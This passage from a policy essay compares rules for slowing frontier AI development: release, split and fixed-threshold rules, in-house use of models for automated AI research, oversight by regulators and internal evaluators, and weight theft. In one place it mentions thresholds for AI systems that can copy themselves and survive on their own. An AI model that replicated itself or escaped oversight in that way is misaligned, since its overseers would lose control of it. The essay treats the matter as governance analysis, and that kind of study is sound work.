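Research use is harder to define. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI models for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement. A limit on everything in between would stop staff from using a new model for much of their programming, while a limit on full automation alone would come too late to prevent most of the acceleration.

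Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, so an employee could presumably use the new model to improve a monitoring tool but not a training method. Some work serves both purposes. Better software for running experiments, for example, helps both safety researchers and the people building the next model. An evaluator reading the company's records would have to decide which purpose was the main one.

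In-house models can also change gradually after review, for example through daily training. The split rule can reduce this problem by comparing a model with the last version that outsiders reviewed rather than with the previous day's version, so that twenty changes of a tenth of a point would count as two points.

Outsiders can check the in-house half of the split rule only if they know which models exist. Kwon and Casper point out that, under current regulation, a regulator often cannot demand information about an in-house model until it has shown that the law covers the model, and it needs that information to show this. New York's law requires large developers to register with the state, but does not require them to register the systems they use internally. By contrast, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. Evaluators who work inside AI companies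 are the closest equivalent so far, and the split rule would be much weaker without them.

### The case for fixed thresholds

Comparisons with rivals are only a rough way to estimate how dangerous a model is. A threshold rule is meant to measure the danger directly, so a company can apply it without information about anyone else. Amodei originally argued for slowing down by comparing a company's models with its safeguards, which doesn't involve competitors' scores. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation along these lines that would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers.

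The threshold still has to be set in the right place. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver knows the edge is close but not where it is. If he is right, nobody can set a threshold just short of the danger, and a cautious one would have to be well below today's best models. He concludes that the companies should stop altogether. Someone who thinks tests can reveal dangerous abilities early enough would set the threshold higher.

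Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Under this wording, AI could take over most of a company's research without meeting the threshold, if new ideas became harder to find at the same rate.

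A fixed threshold does not loosen when a rival advances, but its author can still change it. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that systems at the original threshold did not need them. That may have been correct, but a company that found a threshold inconvenient could make the same change. Requiring an outside body's approval for any loosening could prevent this.

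A threshold on a single measure also lets models improve in other ways. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained networks may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much of model development AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Thresholds could use both, though neither is easy to measure.

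A company could catch up quickly after a temporary limit ends. Suppose it would normally gain two points a month, but a threshold keeps it at 188 for six months. Its researchers keep finding better methods during that time, and two months after the limit ends the company is back on its old trend, at 204. People outside the company then have two months to adjust to a 16-point rise that would otherwise have taken eight months.

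Larsen and colleagues answer that such a limit does harm overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the delay it provided. They add that delaying deployment lets unused capability build up in much the same way, so this is no reason to prefer the release rule. What people do during the six months matters more. The later burst is less dangerous if they use the time to improve security and monitoring, and the delay gains little if they do nothing.

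The most serious objection is that a careful company may fall behind careless ones, which is why Anthropic abandoned its unconditional promise to pause. This is a good argument for putting thresholds into law or a joint agreement, but a weaker argument against a company adopting any on its own. Some safeguards are a small burden compared with a pause, and a company could promise those regardless of its rivals. Häggström rejects the objection entirely. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

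### Choosing a rule by the main risk

People who agree on all these facts can still choose different rules, because they worry about different things.

| Main worry | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using AI products | Release, or the release half of the split rule | Most criminals can use only public models |
| Rivals reacting to new products | Release | It delays the product that starts the reaction |
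| In-house models speeding up AI research | Split, or a threshold for in-house use | The research starts months before release |
| Theft of the weights by a state | Threshold triggered by training | The weights are valuable as soon as they exist |
| One company gaining too much power | None of the five on its own | A limit on the frontier gap would be more direct |

For theft, the threshold should depend on the company's security. METR recommends that developers secure their models' weights before developing more powerful models. In the worked case, A could train the model scoring 190 if its storage could withstand the attackers likely to try to steal the model, and would otherwise have to wait, regardless of B's progress.

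None of the five rules directly limits the frontier gap, which matters more for concentration of power than a model's strength does. The release rule could widen the gap, as when A's grows to 11 points. To limit it, a rule could bar a company from using a model more than, say, five points above the best public one. A would then have to stop using its best model or release a stronger one than it has so far, which could increase misuse.

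The strongest-anywhere rule suits the narrow view that the main danger is somebody reaching a critical ability too soon, and that only the leader can bring that date forward. Even people who hold this view should probably prefer a fixed threshold, because the leader can check its own model against it without knowing who is second.

Someone who takes both misuse and research acceleration seriously has good reason to choose the split rule, with a fixed threshold for in-house use alongside the review. The restrictions on release could then loosen as public models improved, while those on in-house use would stay the same when a competitor trained a stronger model.

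The choice of definition depends on whom someone trusts as well as which risk they consider greatest. A person may consider in-house research the greatest danger and still support the release rule because they expect companies to evade any limit that outsiders cannot see. Someone who trusts the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI has less reason to make that compromise. But those evaluators work under agreements with the companies, and developers without such agreements would still be checking their own compliance.
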